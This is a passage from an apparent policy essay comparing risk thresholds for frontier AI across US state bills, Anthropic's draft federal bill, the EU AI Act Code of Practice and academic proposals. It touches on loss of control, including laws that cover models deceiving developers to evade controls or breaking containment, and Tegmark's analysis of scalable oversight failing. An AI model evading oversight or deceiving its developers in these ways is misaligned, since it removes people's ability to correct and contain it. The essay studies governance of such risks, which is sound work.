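| California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; attacks on critical infrastructure; serious crimes by a model with little human oversight; comparable harms | No release if the risk is unreasonable |
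| New York RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025 | At least 100 | At least $1 billion | The same weapons; serious crimes by a model without meaningful human intervention | No release if the risk is unreasonable |
| California SB 53, enacted 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Expert-level help with the same weapons; a cyberattack or certain crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control | Developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents |
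| Anthropic's draft, 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A biological weapon; a cyberattack; a model evading control | A federal judge may halt the model if the risk is also imminent |

### "Foreseeable and material"

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above the cut-offs in a single incident. The statute does not define "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable developer could have anticipated it, and material if it is large enough to matter to a decision. These words exclude far-fetched and trivial risks, but lawyers could still disagree about, for example, whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic is material, because a pandemic is so unlikely at those odds but would be so harmful.

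California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include a probability, so it can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 60 people, and another has a 1 in 20 chance of causing one that kills 40. Only the first can be a catastrophic risk under the definition, although the expected number of deaths from the second is more than thirty times higher.

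California's definition resembles HSE's limit on accidents that kill 50 or more people, but it sets no maximum frequency. It also has no higher categories of harm, so an accident that kills 51 people is in the same legal category as one that kills everybody.

SB 1047's test of "unreasonable risk" was closer to an acceptance criterion. American courts often judge whether conduct was reasonable by comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability and severity of the harm it would have prevented. This resembles the ALARP test without the requirement of gross disproportion. Courts would have had to work out case by case what "unreasonable" meant for AI, and developers would have had little idea in advance where the limit lay.

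SB 53 gives legal force to a developer's own rules rather than setting one for when a model must be held back. A company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year must publish a framework that includes the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It must comply with that framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of any covered company's revenue for the previous year.

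The law therefore partly addresses the complaint that companies quietly move their thresholds. Companies can still move them, but they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require the justification to be good, and nobody has the power to reject it.

AEI defends this approach by arguing that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Both points have merit. Publishing commitments is useful, but outside inspectors could also check whether companies keep them, which wouldn't require detailed technical rules.

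### Why fifty, and what falls below it

California's legislators gave no reason for either number in the findings that open SB 53. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the cut-offs were always a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and the industry, which wanted them higher. Anthropic then copied them. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, says in a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz that the company took the threshold directly from California law.

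The two figures are of similar size. At the US transport department's $14.2 million per statistical life, $1 billion corresponds to about 70 deaths. But all 50 casualties can be serious injuries, which agencies value at much less than deaths.

The numbers also seem unlikely to change. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend yearly updates to three of the law's definitions, which determine which models and developers the law covers. The definition of catastrophic risk is not one of the three.

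Past disasters show roughly where California's cut-off lies. The 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and severely injured about 50, so it would just exceed the cut-off, mainly because of the injuries. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack would far exceed it, since the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline interrupted fuel supplies to much of the eastern United States for several days, but it would probably fall short because the law counts damage to or loss of property, not disruption.

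The definitions exclude several kinds of harm, whatever their total size. If a model helped criminals commit 10,000 separate frauds worth $500,000 each, the losses would total $5 billion, but no single incident would approach $1 billion. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) notes that fraud is not among the causes that count in Anthropic's draft bill. California also excludes harm from information that was already public in substantially similar form, so its definition depends partly on what could have happened without the model.

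The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-known recent case below the legal threshold for catastrophe. Nobody died, and law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) finds that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused more than $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. California requires developers to report some smaller events, normally within 15 days. One is a loss of control that injures anyone. Another is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face attack fits the second description.

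Mowshowitz says the attack would have triggered nothing under Anthropic's cut-offs. That seems too strong a claim about reporting, since Cimino says the draft separately requires a report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems. The claim is more persuasive about the power to halt a model. After such an attack, the government could argue that the same agents might do far worse next time, but it would have to convince a judge that a disaster above the cut-off was imminent.

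### When may a government stop a model?

Unlike California's law, Anthropic's draft would give the government a way to stop a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays Politico's account of the procedure. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department and paid by the companies they examine, would review each developer and its models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to tell the department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other part of the federal government could do so.

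The word "imminent" could exclude some serious risks. In the previous section's invented example, a model that gave expert help with biological weapons added about a 1 per cent chance of an attack each year. A judge could accept that this risk was foreseeable and material but refuse to call it imminent, because in most years there would be no attack. A test of imminence is better suited to a present, short-lived danger such as a gas leak than to a small yearly chance of a very large disaster.

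*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate who had criticised Anthropic's own safety policy, objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The government would also carry the burden of proof, whereas under ALARP it falls on whoever creates the risk.

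Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July. Bullock noted that even someone who takes safety seriously might limit emergency powers that a president could use against a company he disliked. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since CNA reports that the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. But requiring a judge's approval already provides some protection against abuse, so the standard of proof doesn't necessarily have to be so high as well.

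The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53. According to Calvin, it seems intended to stop states and their courts from suspending a model to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic (2026) had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate if there is no strong federal law. If Congress passed the draft as leaked, developers would face one national severity cut-off with a demanding test attached, and states could not add a stricter one.

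Cimino replied that the cut-offs would not release companies from liability or restrict the government's other powers, and that it was "probably time" to re-evaluate them. On 20 October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would revise the draft. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was unclear what form AI legislation would take and that the states might move faster.

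### "Judged to be acceptable"

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Article 9 covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or controls a safety component in a machine. Under Article 9(5), the provider will have to take measures such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, "is judged to be acceptable".

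The article doesn't specify who judges. In practice the provider will judge first, since it has to run the risk management process, and the national authorities can check its work. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", control those it can't eliminate, and give the system's users the information they need. This wording seems stricter than ALARP because it doesn't mention cost. But the article covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information, so it probably allows some weighing of effort against benefit.

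Article 9 also requires providers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the providers themselves have set beforehand. The maker of a recruitment tool, for example, might decide that the tool may wrongly reject no more than 1 in 200 qualified applicants in any protected group. This rule doesn't apply to frontier models themselves, only to high-risk systems built with them.

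The Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The term covers serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm doesn't have to reach a minimum number of deaths or come from a single incident, so the fraud example that falls outside California's definition could qualify. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties don't include a test for when mitigation is enough.

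### The Code of Practice, step by step

The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code spelling out these duties, and published it in July 2025. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (Future of Life Institute copy) sets out a procedure for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act, and a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way.

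A signatory first lists the systemic risks from its model, which must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. It must then estimate the probability and severity of each, either in numbers, such as percentages and euros, or in words, such as "unlikely" with "high" impact. Anthropic's practice of rating a risk as "low" would fit this format.

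Next, under Measure 4.1, the company defines tiers for each risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, though they can also include the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, and the company must estimate when it will reach that tier and describe the safeguards it would then need. The highest cybersecurity level in OpenAI's 2025 framework is Critical, which GPT-6 Astra reached. If a company in that position uses those levels as its tiers under the Code, it needs to add a higher one.

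The company must also justify in writing how its tiers keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. The requirement to justify the overall risk addresses a gap that Ziosi and colleagues found in the companies' own frameworks. But the Code doesn't explain how to combine the separate risks, so a company could still conclude that the overall risk is acceptable just because it judged each one acceptable.

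When it compares a model with its tiers, the company has to allow a safety margin. The margin must take account of three sources of error:

- The model may improve after the assessment.
- The tests may have failed to bring out everything it can do.
- Someone may get round the safeguards.

Suppose a company sets a tier at the point where novices using the model complete half the steps of a harmless laboratory exercise, and in its own tests novices using its latest model complete 45 per cent. If outside users have usually got ten points more out of its earlier models than its own testers did, the figure is more likely to be 55 per cent, and the company should treat the tier as reached. The Code lets the company choose the size of this margin, as long as it is "appropriate".

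Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. SB 53 has no such rule. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon won't be, the signatory has to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the whole assessment. The rule covers developing and using a model as well as selling it, so a company that follows it could have to interrupt a training run.

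Before putting the model on the market, the company also sends the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, a report explaining why it thinks the risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.2 the report must give the safety margins, describe how the company reached its decision, and state the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. This last requirement is unusual and useful. For example, a developer might write that its argument fails if more than a certain share of forbidden requests gets past its filters, and the AI Office could then ask for the current share. Some parts of the procedure are simpler for a "similarly safe or safer" model, a comparison discussed in a later section.

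The safety margin and the report together make uncertainty a reason not to go ahead. Under Anthropic's draft, by contrast, a judge who was unsure whether a disaster was imminent would have to let the model continue.

### Who checks the company's judgement?

The obvious criticism of the Code is that it lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET (2025), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, acknowledges this. A company with a high tolerance for risk can write tiers that allow a lot of risk, explain them well and still follow every step of the procedure.

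CSET replies that the company has to define its criteria in advance, so it can't adjust its tolerance to suit a model that is ready for launch. The early limits that Koessler and colleagues recommend have the same merit. The requirement is weaker than it sounds, because a signatory may update its framework. But the signatory then has to record what it changed and why, and send the unredacted new version to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. A company that loosened a tier a month before a launch would therefore leave a dated record of the change.

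The public will see much less. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when a model could pose more risk than those already on the market, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risk. Californian law requires large developers to publish the whole framework, subject to redactions. Although Europe demands more of companies overall, it requires them to publish less, and any real check on their criteria depends on the AI Office.

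Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The easiest cases to bring under the Code would concern a missing step, such as a tier that nobody can measure or a report with no safety margin. Showing that a company had followed every step and still accepted too much risk would be much harder, because the Commission would need its own standard for comparison. One possible standard is the other companies' frameworks, which only the AI Office sees in full. If four developers required strong safeguards at a certain level of biological ability and a fifth did not, the fifth would have to explain why.

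That comparison takes skilled people. When the Code appeared, the experts who had led the drafting of the chapter called for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and warned that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to track where the technology was heading. They had written the chapter on the assumption that it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, but they expected the presumption at 10^25 operations to cover hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission changed it. Without a change, the AI Office could spend much of its time reading justifications for models that are far from the frontier.

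## What numerical limits have been proposed for frontier AI?

Laws on frontier AI do not set a maximum probability of catastrophe, but a few people have suggested one. Researchers offered most of the other figures in the literature only as examples of what a limit would look like, not as recommendations.

### Proposals and examples

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has given the clearest figure. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he says that if people accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, an acceptable chance of extinction has to be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Shortform's summary of a podcast interview from the same month gives 1 in 100 million as a yearly limit. Applied yearly to 8.2 billion people, his range allows between 8 and 82 expected deaths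 a year.

Russell's starting point is a thousand times stricter than the NRC's target for core damage, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Applying the same margin to the NRC's target would give a limit on extinction of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million a year. Making extinction only 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown also looks like a small margin, since a meltdown may kill nobody. Russell may have meant that the limit must be at least that strict.

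He added that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. Those multiples correspond to a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 1,000. Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent in ten years would make them one million to ten million. Both ranges come from dividing a guess at the risk by a limit, so they can be no more reliable than the guess.

Beth Barnes heads METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. According to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*, she expects the world to agree that getting AI's benefits sooner isn't worth "whole number percentage risks" of destroying civilisation. She leaves open whether risks below 1 per cent would be acceptable. Jones's model allowed a risk of 4.9 per cent or more, but it compared having AI now with never having it. Barnes was talking about a delay, so the two positions don't necessarily conflict.

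In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, want developers eventually to express their risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. Until then, a developer could describe the harm in words and attach a probability to it. Their example is a limit of 10 per cent a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A second example, labelled fictional, is a limit of 1 per cent a year on the chance of $500 million of economic damage. Both numbers could be mistaken for proposals, but they only illustrate the format, and the paper gives no reasons for them. As a real policy, the first would be lax, since a 10 per cent annual chance compounds to 65 per cent over a decade, and "damage" could mean one substation or a national grid.

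The SaferAI researchers do propose a way to use a limit once somebody has set it. A developer picks a measurable sign of danger, such as a model solving 60 per cent of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and pairs it with a safeguard, such as a given level of security against theft of the model. Any two of the limit, the danger sign and the strength of the safeguard determine the third. Experts would estimate how the three are related. They might judge, for example, which hacking task a model has to master before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company rises by ten percentage points. If the developer can't reach the required safeguard, it has to pause development.

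The limit also serves as a risk budget, which the developer divides among different dangers. A company that wants its model to be good at coding could allot more of the budget to cyberattacks and less to biological threats. Campos and colleagues want expert advice to guide the division, but they also let the company's strategic priorities influence it. In this example, people would face more risk from cyberattacks because coding tools sell well.

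Koessler and colleagues use the placeholders X and Y for the likelihood and severity in their format. They give a 0.01 per cent increase in the chance that a malicious actor obtains a biological weapon only as an example.

### A method without red lines

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, explains how to choose thresholds in more detail than most proposals. It covers eight kinds of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption. It recommends that a developer compare its model with a suitable base case, distinguish minimal from substantial increases in risk, and estimate the likelihood and severity of each outcome. After consulting people outside the company, the developer would decide which combinations of likelihood and severity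 are intolerable and set its thresholds below them with a safety margin.

They recommend thresholds for some outcomes but state that they do not "explicitly draw red lines". They argue that risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and tend to give ranges too broad to show where to draw a line. Even so, they would rather have "good, not perfect" thresholds early than wait for better data. That seems right for dangers that can be tested, such as help with weapons, but it is unclear what a developer would measure for the slower harms on their list, such as a gradual loss of shared social norms.

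At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they intended to define thresholds for severe AI risk before the next summit, in Paris. American and European laws still set no limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe.

### The Compton constant

The physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have worked on estimating the risk that a limit would apply to. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) analyses a scheme in which people use a trusted AI to supervise a stronger one, which then supervises a still stronger one. The researchers call the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, who worked on the atomic bomb. In *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a newspaper article archived by News Sniffer, Tegmark urges AI companies to calculate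 this probability rigorously. A company that did so would still have to decide whether the probability was low enough.

The story about Compton can't settle that, even for those who believe it, because accounts of his figure differ by a factor of about 90. Tegmark's group, which calls the story apocryphal, gives the figure as less than 3 in 100,000, Nautilus as less than 3 in a million, and Horgan as slightly less than 1 in 3 million.

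The group's more useful point is that the risk of losing control grows with repeated attempts to supervise stronger systems. If each attempt has a probability *p* of failing permanently, the chance of still being in control after *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1 per cent chance of failure and one attempt a year, people would have about a 90 per cent chance of keeping control for ten years. With one attempt a month, the chance would be about 30 per cent. To stay within Russell's looser limit of 1 in 100 million a year, a developer making monthly attempts would need to keep the chance of failure below 1 in 1.2 billion per attempt.

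| Source | Harm | Highest chance allowed | Reasoning | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 2025 | Extinction | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion a year | Must be stricter than a limit for meltdowns | Proposal |
| Barnes, 2025 | Destruction of civilisation | Under 1 per cent, no period | Earlier benefits aren't worth more | Opinion on what is too much |
| Jones, 2023 | Extinction | 4.9 to 29 per cent, once | Growth and longer lives against extinction | Result of a model |
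| Campos and colleagues, 2025 | Damage to critical infrastructure | 10 per cent a year | None | Example of a format |
| Campos and colleagues, 2025 | $500 million of damage | 1 per cent a year | None | Example, labelled fictional |
| Koessler and colleagues, 2024 | Malicious actor obtains a biological weapon | 0.01 per cent increase, no period | None | Example |
| Raman and colleagues, 2025 | Severe harm of eight kinds | None | Estimates too uncertain for a line | Method |
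| Tegmark's group, 2025 | Loss of control | None | Defines what to estimate | Measure |

### Borrowed benchmarks

There is no record of AI catastrophes on which to base a limit, so anyone proposing one has to adapt it from other industries. Campos and colleagues would require developers to justify any significant departure from those industries' norms, for example with a detailed cost-benefit analysis. But the norms differ by a factor of 100,000 for accidents that kill 1,000 people.

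Differences in time units also cause confusion. Aviation's limit is one in a billion per flight-hour, which Campos and colleagues convert to one catastrophe per 114,155 years of continuous flying. The strict end of Russell's range is one in a billion per year, which is almost 9,000 times stricter.

Everyday dangers are a more intuitive benchmark. Barnes told an interviewer that an AI catastrophe might be the highest mortality risk that a young, healthy person faces in the next few years. If the chance of dying in one were 1 per cent over five years, it would be about 1 in 500 a year, twenty times HSE's comparison figure for the average risk of dying on the roads. This comparison is a fair way to show one person how large the danger may be, but a poor way to set a limit because it leaves out everyone else who would die.

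The natural rate of extinction looks more suitable, since it concerns the same outcome. There are no past human extinctions to count, so *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates a limit on the rate from how long humans have survived. If natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes carry a constant yearly rate μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). Our species is at least 200,000 years old. It would have had a 1 in 10 chance of lasting that long at a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, and about a one in a million chance at 1 in 14,000. The paper concludes that the true rate is very probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* 2 million years ago lowers the likely upper bound to 1 in 870,000.

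Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested how much their estimate could be biased because only survivors can examine the record. They assumed that humans had to reach some stage, such as science, before anyone could examine it. If extinction were common, the few species that reached this stage would mostly have done so early, and would have a short history. The human record is long, so a high extinction rate remains unlikely. In their simplest model, the correction raises the ceiling from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000 at worst. It becomes severe only if science needed an almost fixed span of nearly 200,000 years to appear, which they find implausible.

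### 0.1 per cent of the natural rate

The NRC's rule that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a neighbour's other risks can be applied to extinction. The risk of human extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, and 0.1 per cent of that is 1 in 87 million, or roughly 1 in 100 million a year.

| Natural risk taken as the background | Yearly rate | 0.1 per cent of it | Expected deaths a year |
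|---|---|---|---|
| All natural causes, nearly certain ceiling | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 14 million | 590 |
| All natural causes, likely ceiling | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 87 million | 94 |
| The same, from the record of the genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 870 million | 9 |
| Asteroids only (Kent) | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion to 1 in a trillion | 0.08 to 0.008 |

The second and third rows fall close to Russell's range, but he reasoned from reactors, so the match is a coincidence and shouldn't add much confidence to either calculation.

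The main weakness is that the first three rates are upper bounds. The true natural rate might be 1 in 10 million, in which case the rule should allow only 1 in 10 billion. An upper bound can show that natural risk is small, but a shorter fossil record would raise it, and a limit derived from it would then allow AI developers to impose more risk.

The limit of 1 in 87 million also covers AI as a whole. If ten developers each released five models a year and the limit were divided equally among the releases, each could carry a risk of no more than about 1 in 4 billion. Hubinger's estimate is nearly a million times the limit for the whole industry.

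### Can a risk that nobody chose justify one that somebody imposes?

Kent objected to the asteroid test on the grounds that an unavoidable danger doesn't excuse an avoidable one. A company that puts arsenic in a river can't defend itself by pointing out that some rivers already contain arsenic. Reactors were justified by their electricity, and the NRC compared their risk with that of other accidents, such as car crashes and falls, only to show that the added danger was too small for the neighbours to worry about. A natural rate can help to identify a negligible risk in the same way, but the asteroid test goes further, because it would allow a risk as large as the natural one, doubling the total.

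Reducing natural extinction risk, perhaps by helping to deflect an asteroid, could justify the risk from AI, but natural risk is small, likely below 1 in 87,000 per year. Even at that ceiling, an AI that posed a single 1 per cent chance of extinction and immediately eliminated every natural threat would need 870 years to offset that chance.

The danger from nuclear war or engineered disease may be much greater, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say their method gives no guarantee about it. If AI made such disasters less likely, that would be a benefit to weigh. But adding these dangers to the background risk would be perverse, because every new weapon would then raise the amount of risk AI developers were allowed to add.

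Comparisons with risks that people choose have a similar flaw. Axios remarks that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a reactor. But a passenger warned of those odds could get off the plane. In Fortune (2026), Russell warns that the big technology companies are gambling with the future of the whole species, most of whom cannot decline the bet. Better benchmarks are therefore limits on imposed risk, such as those for people living beside a reactor, who normally have a regulator acting for them.

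### Putting different harms on one scale

A limit must specify the severity of harm as well as its probability, and AI could cause many kinds of harm. One way to put these harms on a single scale is to convert them into equivalent deaths. HSE's example of an exploding chemical plant values a permanently incapacitating injury at £207,200 and a death at £1,336,800, so about six and a half such injuries equal one death. Dividing financial losses by the value of a statistical life converts them into equivalent deaths too.

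Suppose someone uses a model to attack a power grid, and the blackout kills 10 people, permanently injures 100 and destroys $2 billion of property. The injuries count as about 15 equivalent deaths and the property damage, at $14.2 million per life, as about 141. With the 10 deaths, the total is 166, and property accounts for 85 per cent of it. Many people would object to this weighting because property, unlike lives, can be replaced. No one chose the $14.2 million figure to convert property damage into deaths.

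Developers and legislators implicitly set an exchange rate between casualties and money when they define a cut-off as a number of casualties or an amount of damage. The threshold of xAI, Elon Musk's company, is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion, which implies $10 million per death. California's cut-off implies $20 million per death or serious injury. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars, which implies very roughly $100 million per casualty. These cut-offs also don't add casualties and damage together, so an attack that killed 60 people and did $600 million of damage would fall below both of xAI's figures. At $14.2 million per life, that damage is equivalent to about 42 more deaths, which would bring the total to 102.

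Neither deaths nor money can measure a loss of liberty or control. An AI system could take over a government without killing anyone, and the economy might even grow. Economists use wages to put a price on small risks of death, but they can't do the same for humanity's control over its future because nobody sells small portions of it. Raman and colleagues also include harm to human rights, inequality and unwelcome changes to a society's values in their definition of intolerable risk, and these have no common unit either.

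Severity classes, like the four in aviation, avoid the need for a single unit of harm. A panel could put a permanent loss of control over AI in the top class with extinction and set the same probability limit for both. The panel would have to justify treating the two as equally bad, since someone who thought living under an AI's rule was half as bad as extinction would want to allow twice the probability. Classes also ignore differences in severity within them. If the top class for AI began at 1,000 deaths, the same limit would apply to an industrial disaster that killed 1,000 people and to extinction.

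Russell has asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk "for each type of consequence", NDTV reports. Separate limits are probably the most honest solution, because they avoid converting one kind of harm into another at a rate few people would endorse, but they can't be added up. The American rocket regulator could merge its three limits because all of them concerned harm to people. SaferAI's risk budget also needs a common unit, yet SaferAI lets companies state their tolerance in dollars for cyberattacks and in deaths for biological weapons. A company that did so could not work out how much biological risk it had given up in exchange for a stronger coding model.

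### What developers state

SaferAI has also checked whether developers state any tolerance at all. For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, on a scale from 0 per cent (no mention) to 100 per cent (exemplary). On risk tolerance they looked for four things:

- a description of the most harm the company will accept in each area, at least in words
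- a tolerance that combines severity with probability
- guidance from the public or regulators in setting it
- a justification for any departure from the norms of other industries

Meta scored highest, at 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 16 per cent and xAI at 13 per cent. The other nine companies scored below 10 per cent. Most companies earned some credit on the first point, where Meta scored 75 per cent for listing outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent on that point because it refers to "severe harm" without defining it and sets no acceptance criteria for misaligned models.

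No company scored above 10 per cent on the second point. OpenAI scored 10 per cent for quantifying harm in casualties and dollars, but it doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. Nearly every company scored zero on the last two points. None specified how well its safeguards against misuse must work, for instance by requiring that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to get round them succeed.

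The criteria behind these scores come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and Campos worked on both papers, so a low score means that a company is far from SaferAI's own ideal. SaferAI had also helped one of the 12 companies, the Emirati firm G42, to write its policy. Anthropic's result predates its current policy, which rates some risks in words such as "low". The researchers assessed whether a policy contained a commitment but did not judge how good the commitment was, so a company that consulted the public and then announced that it would accept a 5 per cent yearly chance of extinction could do well on this part of the test.

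Some companies have already written something close to a proper risk threshold. xAI would only have to add a probability and a time period to its figure of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Companies may be avoiding this partly for legal reasons. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, and it is much easier to show that a company exceeded a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year than that it failed to keep a risk "acceptable".

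## Is it enough that each new model adds little risk?

A company that set itself a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would still have to decide which risk the limit covered. An absolute criterion applies the limit to the whole risk of some harm, while a marginal criterion applies it only to marginal risk, the risk that the company's model adds to a chosen baseline. Suppose criminals already have a 1 per cent chance each year of shutting down a national power grid, and a new model would raise this to 1.005 per cent. The whole risk would be about 100 times the limit, but the added risk, 1 in 20,000, would be only half the limit.

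### Added to what?

The result of a marginal test depends heavily on the baseline. In the invented figures below, each row gives the yearly chance of a biological attack if attackers had nothing better than the tools listed. The new model would raise that chance to 2 per cent in each case.

| Baseline | Yearly chance of an attack | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI and no web search | 0.8% | 1.2 points |
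| Web search | 1.0% | 1.0 point |
| The developer's previous model | 1.5% | 0.5 points |
| The best competing model | 1.8% | 0.2 points |
| Openly available models with their safeguards stripped out | 1.9% | 0.1 points |

A developer with a limit of 0.3 points could release the model under the last two baselines but not under the others.

Developers use several of these baselines. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, and its help with AI research to what the company's own researchers could do in 2024. Anthropic defines one of its thresholds for new weapons by comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023. Microsoft includes in its baseline the models openly available at the time, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy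 brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. A review of company policies, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, finds that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use.

### The case for counting only the difference

If a new model gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get, withholding it prevents no attacks and deprives everybody else of its benefits. Many of the hazards, such as biological weapons and computer break-ins, also existed before AI, and an absolute limit on risk would hold a developer responsible for those too.

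For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer marginal limits where AI worsens an existing danger. They add that the increase must be measured in absolute terms. A 5 per cent rise would mean hundreds of thousands more deaths a year from heart disease but less than one more from shark attacks.

Marginal risk is also easier to measure, because a developer can compare novices who have the model with novices who don't. To convert the difference into a number of added attacks, the developer still needs to estimate how many would happen without the model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) builds such estimates from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement. It notes that the approach doesn't carry over directly to loss of control over AI, because there is no earlier level of that risk to compare with. For loss of control, the whole risk is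 new, so marginal and absolute criteria should give the same answer unless the baseline already includes other AI systems.

### Twenty small steps

The main objection is that small additions accumulate. Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1 per cent without AI, and a regulator lets each model add at most 0.1 percentage points to the latest baseline. If developers then release twenty models in succession, each adding the maximum, the yearly chance rises to 3 per cent.

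| Model | Yearly chance after release | Added to the latest baseline | Added to the baseline without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| 10 | 2.0% | 0.1 points | 1.0 point |
| 20 | 3.0% | 0.1 points | 2.0 points |

Every model passes because the baseline moves with each release, yet the risk triples. With a fixed baseline, the second model would have failed. Williams and colleagues call this gradual increase in risk the "boiling frog" effect.

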